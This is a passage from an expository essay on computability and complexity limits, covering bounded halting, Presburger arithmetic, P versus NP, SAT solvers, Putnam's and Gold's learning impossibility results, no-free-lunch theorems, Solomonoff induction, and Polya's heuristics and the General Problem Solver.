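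Asking a model for complete attempts until one passes the check is also weaker than universal search. Achille and Soatto note that a single attempt may run forever, so time must be shared among several attempts. A time limit on each attempt avoids this, but may cut off the only attempts that would succeed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that if every attempt has the same positive chance of success, the expected work is finite, but no fixed amount of work guarantees success.

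There are also limits on how much guidance can speed up the search. Achille and Soatto show that the speed-up from training, measured in bits, equals the information that the past data shares with the new solution. This follows almost directly from their definitions, so it does not predict how much a real model will learn. But it implies that training does not make it easier to find a solution unlike anything in the data.

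Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a lower bound for searches whose only information about a candidate program is how much of a target sequence it reproduces. Under fairly strict conditions, including that only one program generates the sequence and that partial matches score zero, each bit of built-in knowledge at most halves the number of candidates to test. If the shortest program has 100 bits, 70 bits of knowledge still leave roughly a billion candidates in the worst case. A method that works out parts of the program directly from the data can avoid this search, but Silva's own method of this kind misses many programs. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume, then every polynomial-time method misses some short, fast programs.

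Silva's system combines both approaches. It found a short program for Rule 30, a simple rule that produces a chaotic-looking sequence of 0s and 1s. The program is 74.5 bits long, which would slow an unguided search by a factor of about 3 × 10²². Overall, the system solved 2,383 of 3,914 sequences (61%), but many were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones.

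## Problems solvable in principle but not in practice

Universal search is slow mainly because it runs many wrong programs alongside the right one. For a decidable problem, we may already have the right program, because someone has published a decision method and proved it correct. Some of these methods are still too slow to be useful in practice, and for several problems mathematicians have proved that every other method is too slow as well.

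*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* recounts a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, objected that it was not enough to claim a machine could do something without considering how long it would take. Turing agreed that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

### Predicting a program for a limited time

The *bounded halting problem* is to determine whether a program p stops on an input x within n steps. It is decidable, because we can run p for n steps and see whether it stops. No method can be much quicker than this for every program, but some programs allow a shortcut. If a program only counts down from x to zero, for example, we only need to compare x with n.

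Suppose a tester T is always right and always takes far fewer than n steps. We can then adapt the program q from the halting proof. The new q takes the text of a program p and a number n, and runs T to find out whether p stops within n steps when given its own text and n. As before, q then does the opposite of what T predicts.

When q runs on its own text with n equal to a billion, a "yes" from T would make q loop forever, so the answer would be wrong. A "no" after a million steps would make q stop long before its billionth step, so that answer would be wrong too. T can be right only if it returns "no" so late that q has already used up its billion steps. Any correct tester therefore needs about a billion steps to determine whether q stops within a billion steps, which is no better than running q and waiting.

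Bounded halting, the problem of deciding whether a program halts within a given number of steps, has a very simple decision method, which is to run the program for that many steps, but it has no feasible one. Writing down a billion takes only ten digits, and each further digit multiplies the time needed to run the program by ten, so the running time is exponential in the length of the question.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the first results of this kind in 1965. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* warns that short versions of the argument ignore the extra steps one program needs to simulate another. Because of these extra steps, the best tester may need somewhat more than n steps, but it cannot work in many fewer.

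### The cost of deciding Presburger arithmetic

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition only, has had a decision method since 1929. Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that every such method is extremely slow on some sentences. There is a positive constant c such that, for any decision method and any sufficiently large n, some sentence of n symbols takes more than 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ steps.

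This is *doubly exponential* growth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 1/10 and that the bound already applies to short sentences. A computer that performs a trillion steps per second would then need at least this long for the worst sentences:

| Symbols in the sentence | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2³², or about 4 × 10⁹ | 4 milliseconds |
| 60 | 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
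| 70 | 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁹ years |

Adding ten symbols to a sentence squares the number of steps. In seven months, a computer a trillion times faster could handle sentences of 67 symbols instead of 60.

The proof relies on short formulas that describe very large numbers. For example, let D₀(x, y) mean that y = x + x. Let D₁(x, y) mean that there is a z such that D₀(x, z) and D₀(z, y), so y = 4x. Repeating this step gives 16x, 256x and 65,536x, and D₁₀ multiplies x by 2¹⁰²⁴.

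Written this way, the formula roughly doubles in length at each step, because it contains two copies of the previous one. *Proving That Proving Is Hard* (2010) explains a trick that needs only one copy. Instead of "D(x, z) and D(z, y)", we can write "for every u and v, if either u is x and v is z, or u is z and v is y, then D(u, v)". Each step still squares the multiplier, but now adds only a fixed number of symbols, as long as the formula reuses its variable names.

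Presburger arithmetic cannot define multiplication for all whole numbers, but a short formula can define it for all numbers up to an enormous limit. That is enough to describe a program's run for a doubly exponential number of steps. A fast decision method for Presburger arithmetic could therefore be used to predict quickly what programs do in that many steps, which the diagonal argument shows is impossible.

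Fischer and Rabin also proved that the bound applies to the lengths of proofs, for any complete set of axioms that a program can easily recognize. So some true sentences about addition have only proofs too long for anyone to write down. Stronger axioms do not help in general, because the bound on running time covers even methods that make lucky guesses, and one such method is to guess a proof from ZFC and check it. If ZFC is sound, the shortest ZFC proofs of some true sentences about addition are therefore doubly exponentially long too.

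### The bound for the real numbers

Fischer and Rabin state a lower bound of 2ᶜⁿ for the real numbers with addition only. The bound still applies when the language includes multiplication, because a method for the larger language must also decide every sentence about addition. A footnote in Dean and Naibo's full paper correctly gives the bound for the real numbers with both operations as 2ᶜⁿ, but their blog summary credits Fischer and Rabin with a doubly exponential one.

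Albert Meyer's 1975 survey, *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets*, mentions methods for the real numbers that take at most doubly exponential time. *Quantifier elimination* is the technique that turns "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" into b² ≥ 4c. Davenport notes in *On the Brown–Davenport construction* that quantifier elimination over the real numbers is doubly exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. But someone who wants only a yes-or-no answer may not need to write out the whole simplified formula.

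As Meyer points out, a lower bound of 2ᶜⁿ means there is no efficient way to carry out Tarski's decision method.

### Rabin's conclusion about theorem provers

Rabin drew a much broader conclusion in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974). Programs for proving theorems had been disappointing, and Rabin suggested that "this bad behavior of theorem proving programs is inherent". This applied to any general prover for first-order logic, for propositional logic (which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not"), or for even a very elementary decidable part of mathematics. Rabin expected the shortest proof of a rather short sentence to be impractically long "very often, perhaps even almost always". Dean and Naibo base their argument about AI partly on this work.

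Fischer and Rabin's theorem guarantees only one hard-to-decide sentence of each sufficiently large length. Such sentences could be a tiny fraction of all sentences, so the theorem does not support "almost always". "Sufficiently large" might also mean longer than anything people would ever write.

Larry Stockmeyer and Meyer addressed the worry about length by studying a decidable theory whose sentences can mention natural numbers, the step from each number to the next, and finite sets of numbers. Meyer reports their result that any circuit able to decide every sentence of 616 symbols in this theory must contain at least 10¹²³ operations. If each operation were only as large as a proton, the circuit would fill the known universe.

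A table of the correct answers to these finitely many sentences exists, but nobody could ever build a circuit containing it, because the bound applies to those circuits too. The result does not show how many of the sentences are hard, since it covers only circuits that answer all of them correctly.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to von Neumann asking how quickly a machine can determine whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols (Gödel 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He measured this by the number of steps the best machine needs for the hardest formula. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, trying every text of 1,000 symbols would take about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ attempts, and Gödel wanted to know how much better a machine could do.

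Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could entirely replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The decision problem would still be undecidable, but we could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the question further. For example, if φ(n) were exactly n², a computer that performs a trillion steps per second could determine in 100 seconds whether a statement has a proof of ten million symbols.

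Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. The proof that the decision problem is undecidable seemed to show only that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, much as the diagonal argument for bounded halting gives a lower limit of about n steps. Some other finite problems had also turned out to need far fewer steps than trial and error. Gödel wondered whether testing if a number is prime might be another example. Trial division on a hundred-digit number can require up to 10⁵⁰ divisions, but in 2002 three Indian computer scientists published a method that takes polynomial time.

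The letter became known only in the late 1980s. Urquhart (2014) writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* that the letter's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, which by then was the most famous open problem in computer science.

### P and NP

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" instance has evidence of at most polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is in NP, but whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question. If it is, then whenever solutions to a problem are easy to check, there is an efficient way to find out whether one exists.

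Gödel's question is in NP because a proof checker can quickly verify a proof of n symbols. Another example is *satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a formula makes the formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false. Checking a given choice is easy, but with n letters there are 2ⁿ choices to try.

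In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook showed how to translate every problem in NP into questions about such formulas. Levin independently discovered the same phenomenon. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

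Gödel's problem is NP-complete too, if we measure the size of an instance by the length of the proof. A formula of first-order logic can express "some choice of true and false makes this SAT formula true". If there is such a choice, substituting it gives a short proof, and if there is none, the first-order formula has no proof. So a fast way to find short proofs would also solve SAT quickly.

### What P = NP would and would not give

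If P = NP, there would be a polynomial-time method for finding proofs of a given length, factoring numbers and solving thousands of scheduling and design problems. Most modern encryption would be breakable in principle, since it is easy to check whether a secret key is correct.

But polynomial time is not always practical. If the best method for SAT took n¹⁰⁰ steps, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a formula with ten letters, while trying all the choices would take 1,024. The polynomial method would become faster only beyond about 996 letters, where both methods would take too long to use. Gödel's prediction about mathematicians depends on φ(n) growing like n or n². If it grew like n¹⁰, searching the proofs of ten million symbols would take about 10⁵⁰ years, compared with 100 seconds for n².

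A proof that P = NP might not give us a new program. It would show that universal search solves every satisfiable SAT instance in polynomial time, but the constant factor would still be enormous, and we might not learn which program makes the search fast.

Even if SAT had a practical method, the halting problem would still be undecidable. The hardest sentences of Presburger arithmetic would also still take doubly exponential time, because Fischer and Rabin's lower bound holds whether or not P equals NP.

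A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method for SAT, but not a method that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps for a formula with n letters. That growth is exponential, but for 100,000 letters it comes to only about 22,000 steps.

### Where the question stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but AI systems had settled two closely related questions that autumn. The *exponential time hypothesis* was the conjecture that every method for 3SAT, the version of SAT in which each bracket contains three letters, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c greater than 0. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted it in late October with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. The result matters less for solving actual formulas. For a million letters, √log n is about 3.7, so the algorithm reduces the exponent from a million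 to roughly 270,000, ignoring constant factors.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant had proposed in the late 1970s. The *permanent* of an n × n grid of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. The *determinant* is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant can.

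Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes at least n to the power of a constant times the cube root of log n operations, and OpenAI's has a fourth root instead of a cube root. Both exponents grow without limit, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but the exponents grow very slowly. If the constant were 1, Anthropic's bound for a grid with a million rows would be only about n²·⁴. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations, which is far more than either bound.

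VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can look at the individual digits of a number. According to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade said that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods.

Experts disagree about how long it will take to settle P versus NP. Aaronson wrote in a blog post on 25 November 2026 that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), he repeated his old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine". Such predictions have a poor record, and the recent run of AI proofs gives some reason to side with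 Aaronson. But those proofs are weak evidence about P versus NP if settling it needs a different idea.

### Hard problems with easy instances

Engineers solve very large instances of SAT every day. To check that a new chip design behaves like the old one, they write a formula for "some input makes the two circuits give different outputs" and run a *SAT solver*. If the solver proves that no choice of values makes the formula true, the designs are equivalent. Industrial formulas often have hundreds of thousands of letters, and some have millions. With a million letters, the number of possible choices has more than 300,000 digits.

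Most modern solvers avoid trying every combination of true and false values by recording which guesses lead to contradictions. Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not a or b", "not b or c" and "not a or not c". If the solver guesses that a is true, the first clause forces b to be true and the second forces c to be true, which contradicts the third. The solver then adds "not a" to the formula and never tries that guess again. In a large formula, a contradiction may depend on only three of the many guesses made so far, and the clause the solver adds then rules out one eighth of all possible combinations.

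This is good evidence against Rabin's "almost always", at least for the formulas that engineers write, but not evidence that P = NP, because these solvers aren't guaranteed to succeed and fail on some small formulas. One such formula states that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no two sharing. This is obviously false, and the formula has only 420 letters. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed to refute formulas of this type, using the kind of reasoning these solvers use, grows exponentially with the number of holes. Randomly generated 3SAT formulas with about 4.3 brackets per letter can also be very hard to solve, even with only a few hundred letters.

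The size of a formula does not reliably predict how hard it is to solve. Formulas that encode the breaking of a good cipher can be smaller than many industrial ones, yet solvers cannot solve them. Industrial formulas probably tend to be easy because people designed the circuits and programs behind them in an orderly way, much as Vardi argued about programs that halt, but nobody has a complete explanation. Fortnow's post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) uses the name "Optiland" for the present situation, in which AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits of P = NP while encryption remains unbroken.

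Fischer and Rabin's theorem, like the theory of NP-completeness, concerns the *worst case*, the hardest instance of each size. A special class of instances can be much easier. If every bracket in a SAT formula contains at most two letters, for example, the problem is in P. "Not a or b" then means "if a, then b", so a program can follow these implications from letter to letter. The formula has no solution exactly when the implications lead from some letter being true to the same letter being false, and from its being false back to its being true. Similarly, tools for checking software easily decide many sentences of Presburger arithmetic. Those sentences usually contain no alternation between "for every" and "there is", which the sentences in Fischer and Rabin's proof need to describe long calculations.

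A worst-case bound also doesn't determine how hard a particular question is. *Proving That Proving Is Hard* shows how to write a short sentence about the real numbers stating that every whole number up to some enormous limit has a pair of primes above it that differ by 2. Fischer and Rabin's theorem implies that some sentences in the same language have only very long proofs, but not that this is one of them. Dean and Naibo add that the questions mathematicians choose to study might be easier than arbitrary ones, but might also be harder.

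Cryptographers need instances that are reliably hard, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for them. It would show that every fast method fails on some instances, but a cipher is safe only if fast methods fail on nearly all the keys people actually use.

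## Why no learner can master every rule from examples

The methods described so far start from an exact statement of the task, but often the solver has only examples and must infer the rule behind them. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will probably continue with 32, but the next number is 31 if the nth number is the most regions a circle can be cut into by straight lines between n points on its edge.

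Infinitely many rules fit any finite list of examples. A program that only stores the examples in a table fits them too, but it doesn't help with a new input.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In the simplest version of the problem, a predictor has to guess each bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears. It must always give an answer, and it succeeds if every guess is right from some point on. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

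Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. We can defeat it by making each bit the opposite of its guess. The first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. The next guess is 1, so the next bit is 0. Now there is a tie, so the guess is 0 and the bit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every bit wrong.

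The same construction works against any predictor P. Anyone who has P's program can calculate the sequence by running P and reversing each guess, so the sequence follows a computable rule. A predictor that gives probabilities instead of definite guesses can be defeated too. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, does this by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

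In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". For any predictor P, we can build another that succeeds wherever P does and also on a sequence that defeats P. The new predictor starts by copying P, then switches between copying P and predicting that sequence each time it makes a mistake. It can keep making mistakes forever only if both methods do. Belot also points out that every predictor has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and so succeeds only on sequences where the original fails.

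Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam thought that someone using such a formula should be able to discover, for example, that the objects in prime-numbered positions are all red. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and proposed considering only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. This restriction avoids Putnam's argument but excludes most rules, even though one predictor can cover far more than Carnap's laws.

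### Predictors and lists

Suppose a program can list rules r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, each of which gives a bit for every position. A predictor can then predict each bit with the first rule on the list that agrees with all the bits so far. If the true rule is r₇, the predictor makes at most seven mistakes, because each mistake eliminates one of the seven earlier rules.

Such a list can be very broad. For example, we can take every program and add a timer that makes it print 0 if it has not produced the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. The resulting list contains every rule that some program can calculate within that limit, including Putnam's rule about primes. Any other computable time limit would work.

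Conversely, every predictor has a list of this kind. We can start with any finite string of bits and let the predictor's guesses continue it forever. The predictor succeeds on exactly these sequences, and a program can list them because it can list the finite strings. So a computable predictor can master a class of sequences exactly when some list of always-answering rules includes the whole class. Belot credits this theorem to Jānis Bārzdiņš.

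Putnam's result therefore holds because no such list includes every computable rule. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) prove this directly for rules that give whole numbers. Given a list f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This g is computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. This means no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always halt.

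An algorithm can list *all* programs by going through every text and keeping the valid ones. The diagonal argument does not apply to that list because fₙ(n) may never finish, in which case g(n) has no value.

Putnam's result also allows one predictor to master every rule that stays within a given time limit, as long as that limit is computable. For example, the sequence that defeats our predictor for 2ⁿ-step rules must take more than 2ⁿ steps to calculate, since otherwise it would be on the list. Such a predictor could be too slow to be practical, though, and it might make an enormous number of mistakes before it reached the right rule.

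### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that must name a rule as well as predict its results. A learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of a function f, and names a program after each one. It *identifies f in the limit* if it eventually stops changing its answer and the final program computes f on every input. The learner does not have to detect when it has reached its final answer, and usually it cannot.

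Under this standard, a learner can master some classes that no predictor can. Zeugmann and Zilles give the example of self-describing functions, whose first value f(0) is the code number of a program for f. A learner only has to read f(0) and name that program. But no list of functions that always answer includes all of these, because the values of any computable function can follow the right code number. Removing the first value from every function on such a list would give a list of all computable functions that always answer, which is impossible.

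Gold showed that even by this standard no computable learner can master every computable function. Suppose some learner could. After receiving a few values, it outputs a program h. We could continue those values with 0s forever or with 1s forever. Since h cannot compute both functions, the learner must eventually change its answer on at least one of them. We search both continuations until we find a change, keep the values up to that point, and start again. The result is a computable function on which the learner changes its answer infinitely often.

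Rolf Wiehagen later showed that a class is identifiable in the limit exactly when two conditions hold. First, a computable list of programs must include one for every function in the class, though some programs on the list may not always halt. Second, an algorithm must be able to calculate, for any two programs on the list, how many inputs are enough to tell them apart.

Learning is harder still if all the examples are positive. Suppose a learner has to identify a set of numbers from its members alone, and can identify every finite set. We show it 0 repeatedly until it names the set {0}, then 1 until it names {0, 1}, then 2, and so on. We eventually show it every whole number, but it never settles on "all whole numbers". So a learner that can identify every finite set cannot also identify the set of all whole numbers. This is true even if the learner is not computable.

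### The no-free-lunch theorem

Putnam constructed each sequence in his argument to defeat one particular predictor. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved *no-free-lunch theorems*, which instead compare learners by their average performance over all possible rules.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so three bits describe it. There are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds taste good. Suppose that we have tried six kinds. All four cold ones were bad and both hot ones were good, which leaves two hot kinds untried. One learner concludes that hot bowls are good. Another perversely concludes that the last two are bad. Four rules still fit what we know:

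| The last two bowls | "Hot bowls are good" | "The last two are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 2 right | 0 right |
| Only the first good | 1 right | 1 right |
| Only the second good | 1 right | 1 right |
| Both bad | 0 right | 2 right |
| Average | 1 right | 1 right |

If all four rules count equally, both learners average 50% on the untried bowls, and so does any other pair of guesses. The same is true whatever the first six bowls taste like, so every learner also averages 50% on the untried bowls over all 256 rules.

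The arithmetic is correct, but counting all the rules equally is a strong assumption. It makes each untried bowl a fair coin toss, no matter how the others tasted, so no learner can do better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier criticism that this assumption is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

Wolpert claimed that anyone who prefers one learning algorithm to another needs to justify giving some rules more weight than others, but never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares two scientists who choose differently among the same algorithms. Wolpert holds that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's, even if one chooses the algorithm that did best on held-back data and the other chooses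 the one that did worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert does not provide one. They defend a weaker claim, which requires no weights, that any learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Many standard algorithms also take a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses, and we can ask how well they do if the model is right. If we assume that taste depends on just one of the three features, the only rule that fits the six bowls is that hot bowls are good. This assumption may be false, but the user has stated it openly.

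### A preference for simple rules

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data tend to follow simple rules. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Among all bit strings of a given length, at most about one in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than the string itself. An average that counts all rules equally is therefore almost entirely an average over rules with no pattern to find. Real data sets, however, can often be compressed a great deal.

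Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. Even an untrained network with random settings was more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones. In another test, they turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well, although the images lacked the spatial structure that such networks are designed to use.

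A user also does not have to pick the right learner for each problem by hand. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could choose the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-back examples. There is a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to doubt that people can largely automate machine learning or science.

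This is a convincing reply to the argument from averages, but it does not answer Putnam's argument. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate the sequence that defeats it, so a short predictor can fail on a very simple sequence, such as 101010…. For a huge trained network, the program we know how to write for the defeating sequence contains the whole network, and such a sequence is unlikely to come up by chance.

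A simple rule can also be impractical to learn. A short program can produce the output of a good cipher with a 128-bit key, yet nobody knows a practical way to predict the next bit without the key. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that standard networks do only a limited amount of calculation per input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that gives every computable rule some weight. The version that Levin later made precise combines all programs' predictions of the next bit. A program of l bits has a weight of 2⁻ˡ, as in universal search, and is excluded once it makes a wrong prediction.

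If the true rule has a 100-bit program, this predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence. Each time that happens, the total weight of the remaining programs falls by at least half, but the total can never fall below the true rule's own weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A predictor that tries rules one at a time might have to eliminate about 10³⁰ of them before reaching the true one.

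Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. This is because some programs keep running without printing a next bit, and no algorithm can always tell whether they eventually will. As we run the programs for longer, the estimated probabilities eventually settle, but we can never be sure how close they are to their final values.

Sterkenburg is skeptical of the view, still held by some researchers, that this predictor is an ideal for practical learners to approximate. Every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, so it loses the property that made the ideal attractive. The weights also depend on the programming language, and with a suitable choice of language any computable predictor counts as an approximation. Without a reason to prefer one language, the advice to approximate this predictor means little more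 than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learner has a bias that suits some data and not others, and that researchers should try to find out which data it suits. Goldblum and colleagues could accept this. Their evidence suggests that the bias of neural networks suits many of the kinds of data people collect. This is an empirical claim, so no theorem about all computable rules could establish or refute it.

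### Keller's argument about automatic programming

Andreas Keller argues in the essay series *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) that nobody can fully automate programming. He starts from the fact that no algorithm lists all computable functions that always give an answer. He infers that a programming system that writes only correct programs must fail to produce a result for some specifications, and that one that always produces a result must sometimes be wrong. Keller says creative humans can correct each gap or mistake, but no algorithm can correct them all on its own.

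The premise is true, and it limits one kind of system, the kind that only writes programs that always halt. If we ran such a system on every possible specification side by side, we would get a list of always-halting programs, and some computable function would be missing from it. The system could never write a program for that function, however we described it.

But a system does not have to restrict itself to programs that always halt. If a task comes with a test for correct outputs, and the test always finishes, the three-line program that tries every possible output performs the task whenever any program can. Otherwise, it may run forever on some inputs. Universal search also runs programs that never halt, without getting stuck on them.

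Keller is still right that no algorithm can write a correct program for every exact specification, even counting only the specifications that some program meets. If the task is given only as examples, no test can check the program on inputs that have not appeared yet, and Putnam's and Gold's limits apply. But full automation in the ordinary sense only requires a system that does the work of human programmers, who also make mistakes and leave some tasks unsolved.

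Keller's exception for creative people resembles one that Putnam made for scientists. Putnam described a method that uses the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it for good. Sterkenburg replies that this method is only a framework until something determines which hypotheses are proposed, and that it is in the same position as the probabilistic methods Putnam rejected. If an algorithm proposes the hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies to the whole system. If people propose them, a probabilistic learner could use the same proposals. To show that people escape the limit, Putnam or Keller would have to establish that people would eventually propose every computable rule. Neither the diagonal argument nor the fact that no algorithm can list all the always-halting programs and no others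 is a reason to think they would.

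## Checklists, rules of thumb and human insight

Mathematicians solve problems without running every possible program in order of length. If they follow some other general method, someone should be able to write it down. Many students assume someone already has. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies how people learn mathematics, reports in *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) that nine out of ten students in a 1983 American survey agreed with the statement "There is always a rule to follow in solving mathematics problems". Schoenfeld thinks this belief is harmful because students who expect a ready-made rule may give up within minutes when they don't have one.

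### Polya's list

The mathematician George Polya wrote the best-known set of instructions, *How to Solve It* (1945), which has sold more than a million copies. It divides problem solving into four stages: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan and looking back. Each stage comes with questions, such as "What is the unknown?" and "Do you know a related problem?"

One of Polya's examples asks for two quantities whose sum is 78 and whose product is 1,296. To understand the problem, we call the quantities x and y and write x + y = 78 and xy = 1,296. For the plan, we look for a related problem. Replacing y with 78 − x gives x² − 78x + 1,296 = 0, which anyone who has learned the quadratic formula can solve. The answers are 24 and 54. Looking back means checking that these have the right sum and product.

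Most of the difficulty is in devising the plan. Polya's list includes the question "Do you know a related problem?" but doesn't supply one. Someone who has never seen the quadratic formula might get further with his suggestion to try a more special problem. If the two quantities, which add up to 78, were equal, each would be 39 and their product would be 1,521. So suppose they are 39 + d and 39 − d. Their product is then 1,521 − d². This has to equal 1,296, so d² is 225 and d is 15, which gives 54 and 24 without the formula. But the list doesn't specify which special case to try, and most special cases don't lead to a solution.

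Polya knew this, and the book's entry on rules of discovery gives the first rule as "to have brains and good luck" and the second as waiting for a bright idea. It compares infallible rules for all mathematical problems to the philosopher's stone. Behmann had made the same comparison in 1921, but still hoped to find such rules. Polya offered a collection of *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. In the preface to a later book, *Mathematical Discovery*, Polya added that a perfect universal method could still be useful as an ideal, just as the North Star has guided many people though nobody has reached it.

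### The General Problem Solver

A list of questions relies on the reader's judgment, so it is not an algorithm. In the 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to replace that judgment with a program. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they sought a theory that would predict how a person performs on a given task and explain which mental processes are involved. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

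GPS used *means–ends analysis*. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation could not yet be applied, GPS set a subgoal of creating the conditions the operation needed.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows part of a GPS run on a logic exercise. The task is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R" using a fixed set of rules. GPS first detects that R is on the wrong side and applies a rule that swaps the two halves. The left half is now "if not P then Q", but the goal has an "or" there. GPS tests a rule that doesn't fit this expression, finds that making it fit would be no easier than the original task, and rejects it. It then finds a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q, checks that the result is identical to the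 goal, and stops.

Means–ends analysis can stall on a puzzle that a child could solve. Suppose a robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. It has to stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. At the start, the green block is on the table and the blue block is on the red one.

The robot has two differences to remove: red is not on green, and green is not on blue. If it starts with red, it has to move blue to the table before it can put red on green, and red is then in the way when green has to go on blue. If it starts with green, it can put green on blue at once, but red is then at the bottom of the pile, and the robot has to take green off again to free it. Whichever goal comes first, the robot has to undo it to reach the other, so a program that never takes a step away from the goal gets stuck.

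Three moves are enough: blue to the table, green onto blue, red onto green. This plan prepares for one goal, completes the other, and then returns to the first. AI researchers call the puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman. (On Meaningness, the website of the former AI researcher David Chapman, all three blocks start on the table, and only starting with red causes trouble.)

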